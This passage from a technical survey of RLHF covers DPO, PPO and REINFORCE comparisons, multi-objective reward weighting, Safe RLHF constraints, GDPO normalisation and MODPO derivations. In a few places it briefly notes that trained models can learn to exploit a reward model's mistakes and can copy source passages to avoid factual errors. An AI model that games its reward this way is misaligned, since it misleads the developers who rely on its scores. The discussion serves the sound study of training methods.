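| DPO | 52.8 | 40.4 | 8.66 | 1,502 |
| PPO | 58.6 | 43.8 | 8.74 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | 85.0 | 57.6 | 8.98 | 2,200 |

Arena Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model, and MT-Bench scores them out of 10. On Arena Hard, PPO and REINFORCE differed by 26.4 points and DPO and PPO by 5.8, so the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm mattered more than the choice between DPO and PPO. Neither DPO nor PPO differed clearly from the starting model on Arena Hard, given margins of error of almost 3 points.

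The comparison also gave the reinforcement learning methods more information. Their reward model was trained first on helpfulness ratings, which DPO did not use, and then on preferences weighted by strength. The weighting alone doesn't explain the gap, since a version of DPO that also used it scored 52.9. The results also depended heavily on the quality of the reward model. With the older Llama 3 70B reward model, which scored 88.8% on RewardBench compared with 94.1% for the new one, PPO's Arena Hard score fell to 49.3, below DPO's.

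A version of GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers on all three tests. REINFORCE's answers were 46% longer than DPO's, and language models used as judges tend to give long answers higher scores. REINFORCE also led on AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for length, so length probably doesn't account for the whole advantage. The researchers also searched more settings for PPO than for DPO, and used MT-Bench to help choose which version of each model to keep. Training took 16 node-hours for DPO, 50 for PPO and 64 for REINFORCE, on nodes of eight GPUs.

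The results show that reinforcement learning with a strong reward model could greatly improve this model's scores. They don't isolate the effect of using fresh responses, because the methods also differed in data, tuning and compute.

### Noisy rewards in a 2026 recipe

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained an open model with 106 billion parameters. The last of the eight training stages is RLHF, aimed at concise, helpful and harmless answers. The team chose RLHF over DPO so that the reward would act on the model's own responses.

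The scores came from an existing open reward model and have no upper or lower limit and no common zero. Rejected responses in one dataset averaged 12.1, and preferred responses in another averaged −4.2. These averages therefore don't show which dataset has better responses.

Chang and colleagues also found that a higher score from the reward model didn't always mean a better response, so they ran RLHF last to limit how long the model could learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. They also lowered the scores of overlong responses, but only when the original score was positive. This cutoff is arbitrary because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary.

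The prompts were also chosen so that the reward model could judge them. Prompts from HelpSteer3 produced slow progress and made the model worse at science and at following instructions. Prompts with complex instructions or tool use were also unsuitable. The final run used 75,815 prompts from Anthropic's data without their preference labels.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each response's score with the average for other responses to the same prompt. It usually divides the difference by the standard deviation of the scores, which removes the problem of scale but can magnify noise. If one response out of 16 scores higher and the rest tie, it gets an advantage of 3.75 whether it leads by 1 or by 0.1. The team dropped the division in an earlier stage, which used a noisy AI judge to train the model to search the web. Success on held-out questions ranged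 from 55.8% to 64.8% during training without the division, compared with 49.7% to 58.7% with it.

RLHF raised the model's win rate on the difficult prompts of Arena-Hard v2 from 83.1% to 89.1%, and on creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%. Scores on the mathematics and instruction-following tests that the team monitored changed by at most 1.3 points. The team didn't report a DPO run from the same starting point, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from using reinforcement learning rather than DPO.

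## Optimising several rewards with reinforcement learning

The Amazon team wanted concise, helpful and harmless answers, but its reward model gave each answer a single score. Multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF) instead trains one reward model per criterion and combines their scores using a weight vector. For $K$ criteria with scores $r_k$ and weights $w_k$ that are never negative and add up to 1, the combined score is

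$$r_w(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,r_k(x,y).$$

RLHF then maximises the average of $r_w$ minus the usual KL penalty.

### A weighted sum is ordinary RLHF

In the electrical-repair example, equal weights give combined scores of 1 for A, 1 for B and 1.25 for C. With $\beta=1$, multiplying each reference probability by the exponential of the score gives 1.359, 0.815 and 0.698. Dividing by their sum gives optimal probabilities of 0.473 for A, 0.284 for B and 0.243 for C. Other weights give other models:

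| Weight on helpfulness | A | B | C | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.245 | 0.488 | 0.267 | 0.76 | 1.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.473 | 0.284 | 0.243 | 1.19 | 0.93 |
| 0.8 | 0.703 | 0.127 | 0.170 | 1.58 | 0.51 |

Once the weights are fixed, this is ordinary RLHF with $r_w$ as the score. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the same point about reinforcement learning more generally, noting that the weighted sum goes into the exponent and the rest of the algorithm stays the same. If labellers had compared the responses overall, giving both criteria equal weight and following the Bradley-Terry model, a single reward model would have learned that A and B tie and that C scores 0.25 higher than either. RLHF would then have returned the model in the middle row.

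MORLHF's advantage therefore lies in the data and in the choice of weights. Separate labels record that A is more helpful and B more harmless, where overall labels would record only a tie. A developer can then move from one row of the table to another without collecting new judgements. Each row still needs its own training run, so some methods give the model the reward weights as an input. Others, such as MODPO, aim for the same optimum without reinforcement learning.

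In *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) combined rewards in the simplest way, by giving them equal weight. They trained a small reward model to score politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety from 0 to 1, then used the combined score to train Qwen2.5 models, without a KL penalty, on prompts designed to provoke bad answers. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the average safety score rose from 0.42 to 0.70 and politeness from 0.48 to 0.59. But the same reward model was used for both training and evaluation, so the results can't show whether the language model had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

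### Do weighted sums miss part of the Pareto front?

Many papers on multi-objective training say that no weighted sum can reach the parts of the Pareto front that curve inwards. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for language models, and *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) repeats it.

For example, suppose that C scored 0.8 for harmlessness instead of 1.5. Neither A nor B would beat it on both criteria, but no choice of weights would rank C first. A would have a higher combined score than C whenever helpfulness got at least half the weight, and B would whenever helpfulness got half or less.

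However, a model that answers A half the time and B half the time averages 1 on both criteria. It matches C on helpfulness and beats it on harmlessness, so always answering C isn't on the Pareto front of average scores. The same thing happens in general. If $J(\pi)$ is the list of a model's average scores and a new model follows $\pi_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and $\pi_2$ otherwise, its averages are

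$$J\big(\alpha\pi_1+(1-\alpha)\pi_2\big)=\alpha J(\pi_1)+(1-\alpha)J(\pi_2).$$

The achievable averages therefore form a convex set, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. At each point on the set's front, some line (or plane, with three criteria) touches the set without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives weights for which the point is optimal. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that weighted sums find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may randomise, but can miss some if each policy must always make the same choice in the same situation.

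The front still has no inward curves when the KL penalty is subtracted from each criterion's average. A mixture of two models never has a larger KL divergence from the reference model than the average of their divergences, so its penalised score on each criterion is at least the average of the two models' scores.

Lu and colleagues attribute the front's inward curve to the complicated relationship between a model's parameters and its average scores. That relationship doesn't by itself make the front curve inwards, because the front's shape depends on which averages are achievable. It does make good models harder to find. Training can get stuck at a poor solution, and a limited model may be unable to represent the mixture that would fill a gap in the front. A model that always chooses the most probable response also can't mix responses to a single prompt, although it can still answer A to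 some prompts and B to others.

Even when weighted sums can reach the whole Pareto front, it can be hard to select a particular point on it by setting the weights. Qiu and colleagues give an example with two options, one scoring 0.2 and 0.8 on two criteria and the other scoring 0.8 and 0.2. With equal weights and no KL penalty, every mixture of the two options has a combined score of 0.5, so training could return any of them. With any other weights, training returns a policy that always chooses the option with the higher combined score.

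A KL penalty gives each weight vector a unique optimum, but if the penalty is weak, the result is very sensitive to the weights. If the reference model gives both options equally often and $\beta=0.1$, raising the first criterion's weight from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the second option's probability from 50% to 77%. At $\beta=0.01$, the same change raises it to more than 99.99%. Evenly spaced weights can therefore produce models bunched together on the front. *SURF* (2026) chooses weights to space the models more evenly.

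Qiu and colleagues favour Tchebycheff scalarisation, which measures how far the average on each criterion falls below the best achievable, weights these shortfalls, and minimises the largest. In their example without a KL penalty, when the first criterion has a weight of 0.7, the policy produces the second option 70% of the time.

Lu and colleagues instead adjust rewards during training. One of their methods multiplies the combined reward by a larger number when the latest model has extended the front. They tested it on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity, using three reinforcement learning algorithms and three weight vectors. It improved the average result on each of the three criteria in four of the nine comparisons with fixed weights. In the other five, at least one criterion got worse. Because the multiplier is the same for every criterion, it changes the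 size of the updates but not the balance between criteria. The gains therefore don't show that fixed weights had made part of the front unreachable.

### Constraints

Sometimes a developer would rather set a minimum standard than a weight. Safe RLHF, which Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, introduced, maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on average harm. Written as a minimum $b$ for average harmlessness, with the KL penalty included, the problem is

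$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{help}}]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{harmless}}]\ge b.$$

The standard technique is to introduce a multiplier $\lambda\ge0$ and train on the combined reward

$$r_{\text{help}}+\lambda\,(r_{\text{harmless}}-b).$$

Training raises the multiplier $\lambda$ when average harmlessness is below the threshold $b$ and lowers it, though never below zero, when average harmlessness is above $b$. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) puts weights and multipliers into one formula and shows that, when both are fixed, the optimum is the usual one for a KL-penalised reward.

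In the electrical-repair example, training on helpfulness alone with $\beta=1$ gives an average harmlessness of 0.31. Raising it to the required minimum of 1 takes a $\lambda$ of about 1.04, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.425, 0.277 and 0.298. Dividing the objective by $1+\lambda=2.04$ gives the MORLHF objective with weights of 0.49 on helpfulness and 0.51 on harmlessness, and a KL penalty of strength 0.49. If the developer raised the minimum to 1.5, $\lambda$ would rise to about 1.80. The multiplier is therefore a weight that is set during training to meet the minimum the developer chose.

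A minimum standard only makes sense if the scores have a meaningful zero, which pairwise comparisons don't provide. Dai and colleagues solved this by also collecting safety labels. Labellers marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, then ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers used the safety labels and harmlessness rankings to train a cost model, whose scores are higher for more harmful responses. Its loss treats each safety label as a comparison with an imaginary borderline response whose cost is zero, so unsafe responses should get positive costs and safe ones negative costs.

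Dai and colleagues wanted every response to meet the safety standard, but that is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. This means very safe responses can make up for dangerous ones. In the electrical-repair example, the model meets the minimum of 1 even though it gives full instructions 42.5% of the time.

In "Safe RLHF", researchers trained Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, in three rounds, and human evaluators found that it became more helpful and less harmful. The researchers also report that adjusting the weights during training with a Lagrange multiplier balanced the two goals better than fixed weights did. The improvement over the original chatbot can't be credited to the multiplier alone, because they also collected new prompts between rounds by looking for ways to make the model misbehave.

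Adjusting the multiplier and the model together can make training cycle instead of converging. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which one player chooses $x$ to maximise $xy$ while the other chooses $y$ to minimise it. The solution is $x=y=0$. If both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, each step moves them about 0.5% further from the solution, and after 1,000 steps they are 145 times as far away as at the start. In some problems the average over all steps converges even though the latest step doesn't, but developers normally deploy the latest model. The KL penalty helps because it makes the best model for each $\lambda$ unique, but Li and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to guarantee that standard training converges.

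Their remedy predicts the next update before making each real one. They prove that it converges to the optimum if the model can represent any probabilities, and otherwise to a point near it. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025) similarly finds that the difference between the constrained problem and its multiplier version depends mainly on how well the model can represent the policies it needs. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) shows that if the scores are fixed and the model can represent anything, minimising a function of $\lambda$ alone gives the right multiplier. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of a moving multiplier.

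### Non-linear combinations

A developer can also combine scores with a nonlinear function instead of a weighted sum. The result depends on whether the function is applied to the model's average scores or to the scores of each response. For averages, *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the optimum lies on the same Pareto front if the function's value improves whenever any criterion improves. Such a function is therefore another way to choose a point on the front, and with $K$ criteria, a mixture of at most $K$ deterministic policies is enough to reach that point.

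Applying the curve to each response changes what counts as a good outcome. In the version of the example where C scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.8 for harmlessness, suppose the combined reward is the lower of a response's two scores. A and B then each get 0 and C gets 0.8, so C is the best response, although it would not get the highest reward under any weighted sum. This suits the repair question better, since a careful partial answer is better than choosing at random between dangerous instructions and a refusal. The method is still ordinary RLHF because each response gets a single reward.

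Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow a curve from economics, where an extra loaf of bread is worth more to a hungry person than to a well-fed one. The version they chose leaves the helpfulness score alone and replaces the harmlessness score $r$ with

$$f(r)=\begin{cases}\log(1+r)&\text{if }r>0,\\2r&\text{if }r\le0.\end{cases}$$

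A response that scores 4 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness has the same plain sum, 2, as one that scores 1 for each. With the curve, the totals are 0 and 1.69, so the harmful response ranks lower.

The researchers trained Gemma 2B with and without the curve, and a larger Gemma model judged the results. With ties excluded, the judge preferred the model trained with the curve in 75% of comparisons for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness. Counting each tie as half a win lowers the harmlessness figure to 61%. Removing the flattening above zero made little difference, but removing the doubled penalty below zero made the model much less helpful because it often avoided answering.

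The main comparison was with an equal-weight sum, so a linear reward with more weight on harmlessness might have produced some of the same gain. The curve also depends on where zero lies, which preference comparisons alone don't determine. Adding 3 to every harmlessness score on a prompt can therefore move some responses from the steep part of the curve to the flat part and change the optimum, which would not happen with a weighted sum.

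### Equal weights on unequal scales

Weights also depend on the units of the scores. A one-unit difference in Bradley-Terry scores reflects how consistently labellers prefer one response to another, so one unit of helpfulness and one unit of harmlessness may not matter equally.

Suppose the helpfulness labels contain no errors but a random 20% of the harmlessness labels are wrong. C's harmlessness lead over A shrinks from 1.5 to 0.80. With equal weights, C beats A by 0.25 overall when the labels are correct, but A beats C by 0.10 with the errors. The harmlessness model still ranks every pair correctly, but it has less influence on the total because its labels are noisier, even though nobody chose to give harmlessness less weight. If less consistent labelling halves every harmlessness gap, equal weights have the same effect as weights of 2/3 on helpfulness and 1/3 on harmlessness. Disagreement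 about what counts as harmful can also shrink the gaps.

How a reward model is trained also affects the scale of its scores. Wang and colleagues report that scores from their best HelpSteer2-Preference reward model, a pairwise model, ranged from −33.5 to 2.65 on RewardBench. Scores from a model trained to predict ratings from 0 to 4 usually stayed within that range. If a developer added the two models' scores with equal weights, the pairwise model's score would usually determine the result.

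One remedy is to divide each criterion's scores by their standard deviation over a sample of responses. This removes arbitrary differences in scale but also some real ones. If nearly all responses are equally harmless, it magnifies tiny differences in their scores, including those caused by the reward model's errors. Another option is to have people judge which response is better overall in a few pairs, then fit the weights to their choices by logistic regression. The fitted weights would then correct for the difference in units, as long as those choices reflect the trade-off the developer wants.

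### Normalising before or after adding

Some reinforcement learning algorithms rescale rewards during training, which adds to the problem of units. GRPO, for example, usually subtracts the prompt's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) showed how this rescaling can hide the difference between meeting one criterion and meeting two.

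Suppose the model gives two responses to a prompt, and each response can earn 1 point for accuracy and 1 for format. On one prompt the totals are 0 and 1, and on another they are 0 and 2. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two cases look the same. GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) normalises each reward separately and then adds the results:

| Totals | GRPO | GRPO without division | GDPO |
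|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.5 and 0.5 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1 and 1 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

GDPO then rescales all the signals in a training batch together, which keeps their overall size stable when developers add more rewards.

Liu and colleagues also argue that GDPO can learn from groups in which every response has the same total reward. Their example has three responses that score 1, 1 and 0 on one criterion and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. But with equal weights, each response's two normalised scores cancel exactly, so GDPO gets no more signal from this group than GRPO does.

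When rewards can take any value between 0 and 1, GDPO often does give different signals to responses with equal totals. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) count this as an advantage in *BalCapRL*, their work on image captions at Apple. That is debatable, because under a weighted sum two responses with the same total are equally good. GDPO in effect replaces the weight $w_k$ with $w_k/s_k$, where $s_k$ is the standard deviation of criterion $k$ among the responses to that prompt. Doubling all the scores for a criterion therefore changes nothing, which helps when criteria are scored in different units. But the trade-off between criteria now varies from prompt to prompt. In a group of 16, meeting a criterion that no other response meets is worth 4.0, whereas meeting one that half the group meets is worth 1.9.

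The experiments mostly favour GDPO. Liu and colleagues at Nvidia first trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for correct format. Over five runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO raised average accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. The gains were smaller for a 3-billion-parameter model. GRPO without division reached 29.3% accuracy but never learned the format, although leaving out the division had helped the Amazon team with a single noisy reward.

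The next experiment rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows the results on AIME, an American mathematics competition, in percentages.

| Model | Accuracy before training | GRPO | GDPO | Too long before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
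| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 | 71.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GRPO and GDPO both made responses much shorter and somewhat less accurate, but accuracy fell less with GDPO. Across five tests and three models, GDPO always produced fewer overlong responses than GRPO. It was more accurate in ten of fifteen comparisons, less accurate in four and equal in one. On programming tasks with a third reward for code that runs without errors, code from the two methods passed similar shares of the tests, but GDPO's code had fewer bugs and fewer of its responses were too long.

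Changing the reward weights didn't reliably change which reward the models prioritised. Keeping responses short is much easier than solving hard problems, so the models learned it first whichever method trained them. Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.5 had little effect on how many responses were too long, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference.

Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct, another non-linear combination, worked better. For the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO, this raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above its level before training, but also raised the share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%. Smaller changes to the weight then had more predictable effects.

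### When gradients conflict

Separate rewards can also pull the model's parameters in opposite directions. If making a response more likely helps one criterion as much as it hurts another, the effects cancel and the model stops learning from that response. Some methods therefore look for updates that harm no criterion. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Compromise* that this is too cautious, because a temporary loss on one criterion may lead to a better model overall.

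Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, starts from an advantage for each criterion, which measures how much better or worse than expected the response is. When one criterion has a negative advantage but the weighted combination of the others, $S$, is positive, the method multiplies the negative advantage by

$$m=2\,\sigma(-S/\tau),$$

where $\tau$ controls how gradually the leniency sets in. Suppose a response has an advantage of 1 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, with equal weights and $\tau=1$. A weighted sum gives zero. Here $m=0.538$, so the combined advantage is $0.5-0.5\times0.538=0.231$ and the response becomes more likely.

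In the tests, Llama-3.1-8B was trained with one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and DeepSeek-V3.2 rated its answers. Pareto-Lenient Consensus scored 5.71 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness. Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization, an earlier method for handling conflicting gradients, scored 5.18 and 8.87. The better of two models trained on a single reward scored 5.79 and 8.47. The listed competitors didn't include standard MORLHF with a fixed weighted sum, which would have been the most direct comparison.

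The theory behind the method is less convincing. Tan and colleagues describe a model as trapped if the gradients cancel while some criteria could still gain at another's expense. But this is also true of a model on the Pareto front that balances two conflicting criteria, where the gradients cancel because the model has reached the optimum for the weights given to those criteria. If a model could represent any probabilities, it would be at such an optimum whenever the weighted gradients of the KL-penalised objective cancelled. Real models can get stuck short of the optimum, but cancelling gradients alone don't show that they have.

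The leniency also works in the opposite direction to the curve that Maura-Rivero and colleagues use. If the helpfulness advantage rises from 1 to 3, the harmlessness penalty in the example keeps only 9.5% of its strength. The method therefore penalises harm least when a response is unusually helpful, which is risky for requests such as the electrical repair. The measured harmlessness scores were high, so this caused no obvious problem in the tests, but a minimum standard for each response would be better when some harms are unacceptable.

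### Do several scores beat one?

Scoring more criteria doesn't necessarily make a reward model better at overall judgements. Wang and colleagues trained one model on all five HelpSteer2 ratings and another on helpfulness alone. On RewardBench, the five-criterion model scored 92.4% and the helpfulness-only model scored 93.0%. With 2,985 test pairs, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. The five-criterion model did slightly better on difficult chat comparisons and slightly worse on the other three categories.

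One likely reason is that the criteria overlap. Helpfulness and correctness ratings in HelpSteer2 have a correlation of 0.943, so a correctness score adds little once the helpfulness score is known. The helpfulness rating may already reflect the annotators' view of the other criteria. RewardBench also does not measure whether the trade-off between criteria can be changed later.

Separate rewards are more useful when improving on one criterion can worsen another. Ye and colleagues compared captioning models on tests that emphasise different qualities. An existing model, CapRL-3B, scored 82.6 on a test of how well captions help answer questions about an image, up from 70.0 for the model it was trained from. But its captions were about three times as long as the original model's, and its score in head-to-head comparisons of overall quality fell from −34.0 to −50.6. Ye and colleagues trained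 the same starting model with separate rewards for accuracy, completeness and language quality. Their model improved on both tests, with a smaller gain than CapRL-3B on the question test, where it scored 75.0, and a score of −3.8 in the head-to-head comparisons.

The label format matters as well as the number of criteria. The HelpSteer2 responses have both ratings and pairwise labels, so Wang and colleagues could compare the two formats on the same prompts and responses. All the reward models below started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

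| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Pairs, ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Pairs, with a minimum margin | 91.5 |
| Pairs, weighted by preference strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then pairs weighted by strength | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1 |

The weighted version multiplies each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on the strength of the preference. It came within 0.3 points of the ratings model, so neither format had a clear advantage once the pairwise loss used preference strength. Extrapolation means continuing to move the parameters in the direction they moved during the pairwise stage. Models that wrote out a comparison before choosing a winner did worse, scoring at most 88.4%.

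Using both ratings and pairwise preferences probably helped because they contain different information. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one response. Ratings use the same scale for every prompt, from 0 (not helpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful). This makes them easier to combine across criteria and to use as minimum standards, although the best reward model for choosing between two responses also learned from pairs.

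## Reaching the weighted optimum without reinforcement learning

For a fixed weight vector $w$, the model that MORLHF aims for has a known formula. It is the usual KL-penalised optimum with the weighted score $r_w$ in the exponent:

$$\pi_w(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_w(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_w(x,y)/\beta}.$$

MODPO (multi-objective direct preference optimisation) reaches this model without reinforcement learning on the weighted score, by training on preference pairs much as DPO does for a single score. Multi-objective decoding builds it from models already trained on one criterion each, and rewarded soups approximate it by averaging those models' parameters. A newer method, MOPO, replaces the weights with minimum standards, but its solution has the same form.

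### Deriving MODPO

As in the derivation of DPO, take logarithms of the formula and solve for the score:

$$\sum_j w_j\,r_j(x,y)=\beta\,\rho_{\pi_w}(x,y)+\beta\log Z_w(x).$$

DPO would now need pairs labelled according to the weighted score, with new labels for every weight vector. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by using pairs labelled on one criterion, $k$. They move the other criteria to the right-hand side and divide by $w_k$:

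$$r_k(x,y)=\frac{1}{w_k}\Big[\beta\,\rho_{\pi_w}(x,y)-\sum_{j\neq k}w_j\,r_j(x,y)+\beta\log Z_w(x)\Big].$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the labels depend only on the difference in $r_k$ between two responses, so $Z_w$ cancels as before. Replacing $\pi_w$ with a trainable model $\pi_\theta$ gives the MODPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}_k}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta\,\rho_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w)-\beta\,\rho_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)-m}{w_k}\Big)\Big],$$

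$$m=\sum_{j\neq k}w_j\big(r_j(x,y_w)-r_j(x,y_l)\big).$$

The margin $m$ is how much higher the preferred response scores than the rejected one on the weighted sum of all the other criteria, using reward models that stay fixed during training. The code is two lines longer than DPO's.

In the electrical-repair example, suppose the developer has helpfulness labels, weights both criteria at 0.5 and sets $\beta=1$. A scores 1.5 lower than C on harmlessness, so the margin for A over C is $-0.75$. When training starts, the implicit rewards are equal, and the predicted probability under the loss that labellers prefer A is $\sigma(0.75/0.5)=0.818$. Labellers prefer A only 73.1% of the time, so the updates raise C's implicit reward relative to A's. The updates balance when C's implicit reward is 0.25 higher, because $(-0.25+0.75)/0.5=1$, which is the true helpfulness gap. The trained model therefore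 gives C the higher implicit reward, although most of the labels favour A.

### What MODPO needs

Labellers must compare responses on criterion $k$ alone. If they had judged A and C overall, giving both criteria equal weight, their labels would already reflect the harm, and the margin would count it again. MODPO would then put C ahead by 0.875 instead of 0.25.

The margins also have to be accurate and on the same scale as the labels. If the harmlessness model's scores were twice as large, equal weights would put C ahead by 1. A constant added to all the scores for a prompt still cancels out. The reward models score only the recorded responses, so training can't search for new responses that they overrate. But like DPO, MODPO is weak on responses missing from the data.

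The weight $w_k$ must also not be close to zero. At $w_k=0.01$, an error of 0.1 in the implicit reward gap changes the input to the logistic function by 10, so small errors produce very large updates. At zero the loss is undefined. In their safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues got around this by training the harmlessness model with DPO and using its implicit reward as the margin. That model was already the solution for a helpfulness weight of zero.

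MODPO also inherits DPO's problem with one-sided labels. If every recorded helpfulness label favours A, no finite harmlessness margin can outweigh them.

MODPO can work without real preference labels if reward models cover every criterion. The developer labels pairs at random, puts the whole weighted score into the margin and drops the division by $w_k$. Because the labels are random, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability is 50%, which happens when the implicit reward gap equals the margin. The model therefore learns the weighted score from the reward models, and the random labels add only noise.

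### Weighting the losses instead

A simpler method is to run DPO on both sets of labels and weight the two losses, but this averages the label probabilities instead of the underlying rewards. For A and C with equal weights, helpfulness labels favour A 73.1% of the time and harmlessness labels 18.2%. The best fit to both is 45.7%, which implies a reward gap of −0.17 instead of the −0.25 that averaging the rewards would give.

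With larger gaps, DPO loss weighting can even put the worse response ahead, just as pooling different people's labels can.

### The MODPO experiments

Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO in 2023 and 2024 on models with 7 billion parameters. One dataset was a 10,000-item subset of BeaverTails, which contains prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the most controlled test, the researchers relabelled the pairs with two existing reward models, so the true scores were known. They trained models with six weightings of the two objectives and compared the resulting fronts.

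MODPO's front was at least as good as MORLHF's. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness and MORLHF slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because refusing is an easy strategy to find with reinforcement learning. With the stronger of two KL penalties, MODPO's lead was larger, but its models moved somewhat further from the reference model. MODPO beat DPO loss weighting throughout, as well as "DPO soups", which average the parameters of two DPO models.

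With the original human labels, MODPO again had a better Pareto front than MORLHF. The study used GPT-4 to rate harmlessness and GPT-3.5 to rate helpfulness, because rating the helpfulness of answers to the prompts violated GPT-4's content policy. It had no human evaluation.

The second dataset, QA-Feedback, contains questions about Wikipedia passages. Annotators marked irrelevant material, factual errors and missing information in the answers, and compared the answers overall. MODPO did better than MORLHF when the researchers combined the overall preference with any one of the three specific criteria, and in two tests with three criteria. The gap was clearest for relevance and factuality, whose reward models give only +1 or −1 to each part of a sentence. The researchers suggest that these abrupt changes in reward made reinforcement learning noisier.

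In the QA-Feedback experiments, the reward models used in training also scored the results, so the tests can't show whether either method exploited those models' mistakes. Some models trained with a high weight on factuality learned to copy passages from the source, which avoids errors but isn't what most people want from an answer. The overall preference also overlaps with the other criteria. A labeller who marks down an answer for a factual error has already counted factuality once, so factuality has more influence than its weight suggests.

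MODPO's clearest advantage was that it needed less compute. Training one language model took 4.0 GPU-hours on BeaverTails and 9.4 on QA-Feedback, compared with 13.8 and 34.0 for MORLHF. MORLHF therefore used about three and a half times as many GPU-hours, close to the ratio between PPO and DPO in the HelpSteer2-Preference comparison. But MODPO still needs a new training run for every weight vector. Two criteria with weights in steps of 0.1 require 11 models, and three criteria require 66.

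### Multi-objective decoding

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, avoid those extra runs by training one model per criterion and combining their predictions when someone uses them. If each model $\pi_k$ is the optimum for its own criterion, with the same reference model and the same $\beta$, then

$$\prod_k\pi_k(y\mid x)^{w_k}=\prod_k\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_k(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_k(x)}\right)^{w_k}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_w(x,y)/\beta}}{\prod_k Z_k(x)^{w_k}}.$$

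The reference probability keeps an exponent of 1 because the weights add up to 1. The denominator is the same for every response to a prompt, so normalising the product gives exactly $\pi_w$. Here are the numbers for the repair example with equal weights, which mean taking the square root of each probability:

| Response | Helpfulness model | Harmlessness model | Product of square roots | Normalised |
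|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.814 | 0.138 | 0.336 | 0.473 |
| B | 0.066 | 0.614 | 0.201 | 0.284 |
| C | 0.120 | 0.248 | 0.172 | 0.243 |

The last column matches the MORLHF optimum. Choosing one of the two models at random for each request would instead give probabilities of 0.476, 0.340 and 0.184. Multiplying the models' probabilities favours the compromise C because neither model gives it a very low probability.

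The two models must use the same $\beta$ because a weaker penalty gives a model's preferences more weight. If the harmlessness model had $\beta=0.5$ and the helpfulness model had $\beta=1$, equal exponents would produce the optimum for weights of 1/3 on helpfulness and 2/3 on harmlessness.

Errors in the individual models carry over to the combined model at most proportionally. If each model's log-probability for every whole response is within $L$ of its optimal value, the combined model's log-probability is within $2L$ of its own optimal value, and the loss on the KL-penalised objective is at most $2\beta L$. Shi and colleagues prove a related bound.

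### Why decoding one token at a time is approximate

Normalising over every possible response is impractical, so Shi and colleagues combine the models one token at a time. For each possible next token, they raise each model's probability to that model's weight and multiply the results, then pick the token with the highest product. This is the same as picking the token with the highest weighted average of the models' scores, called logits.

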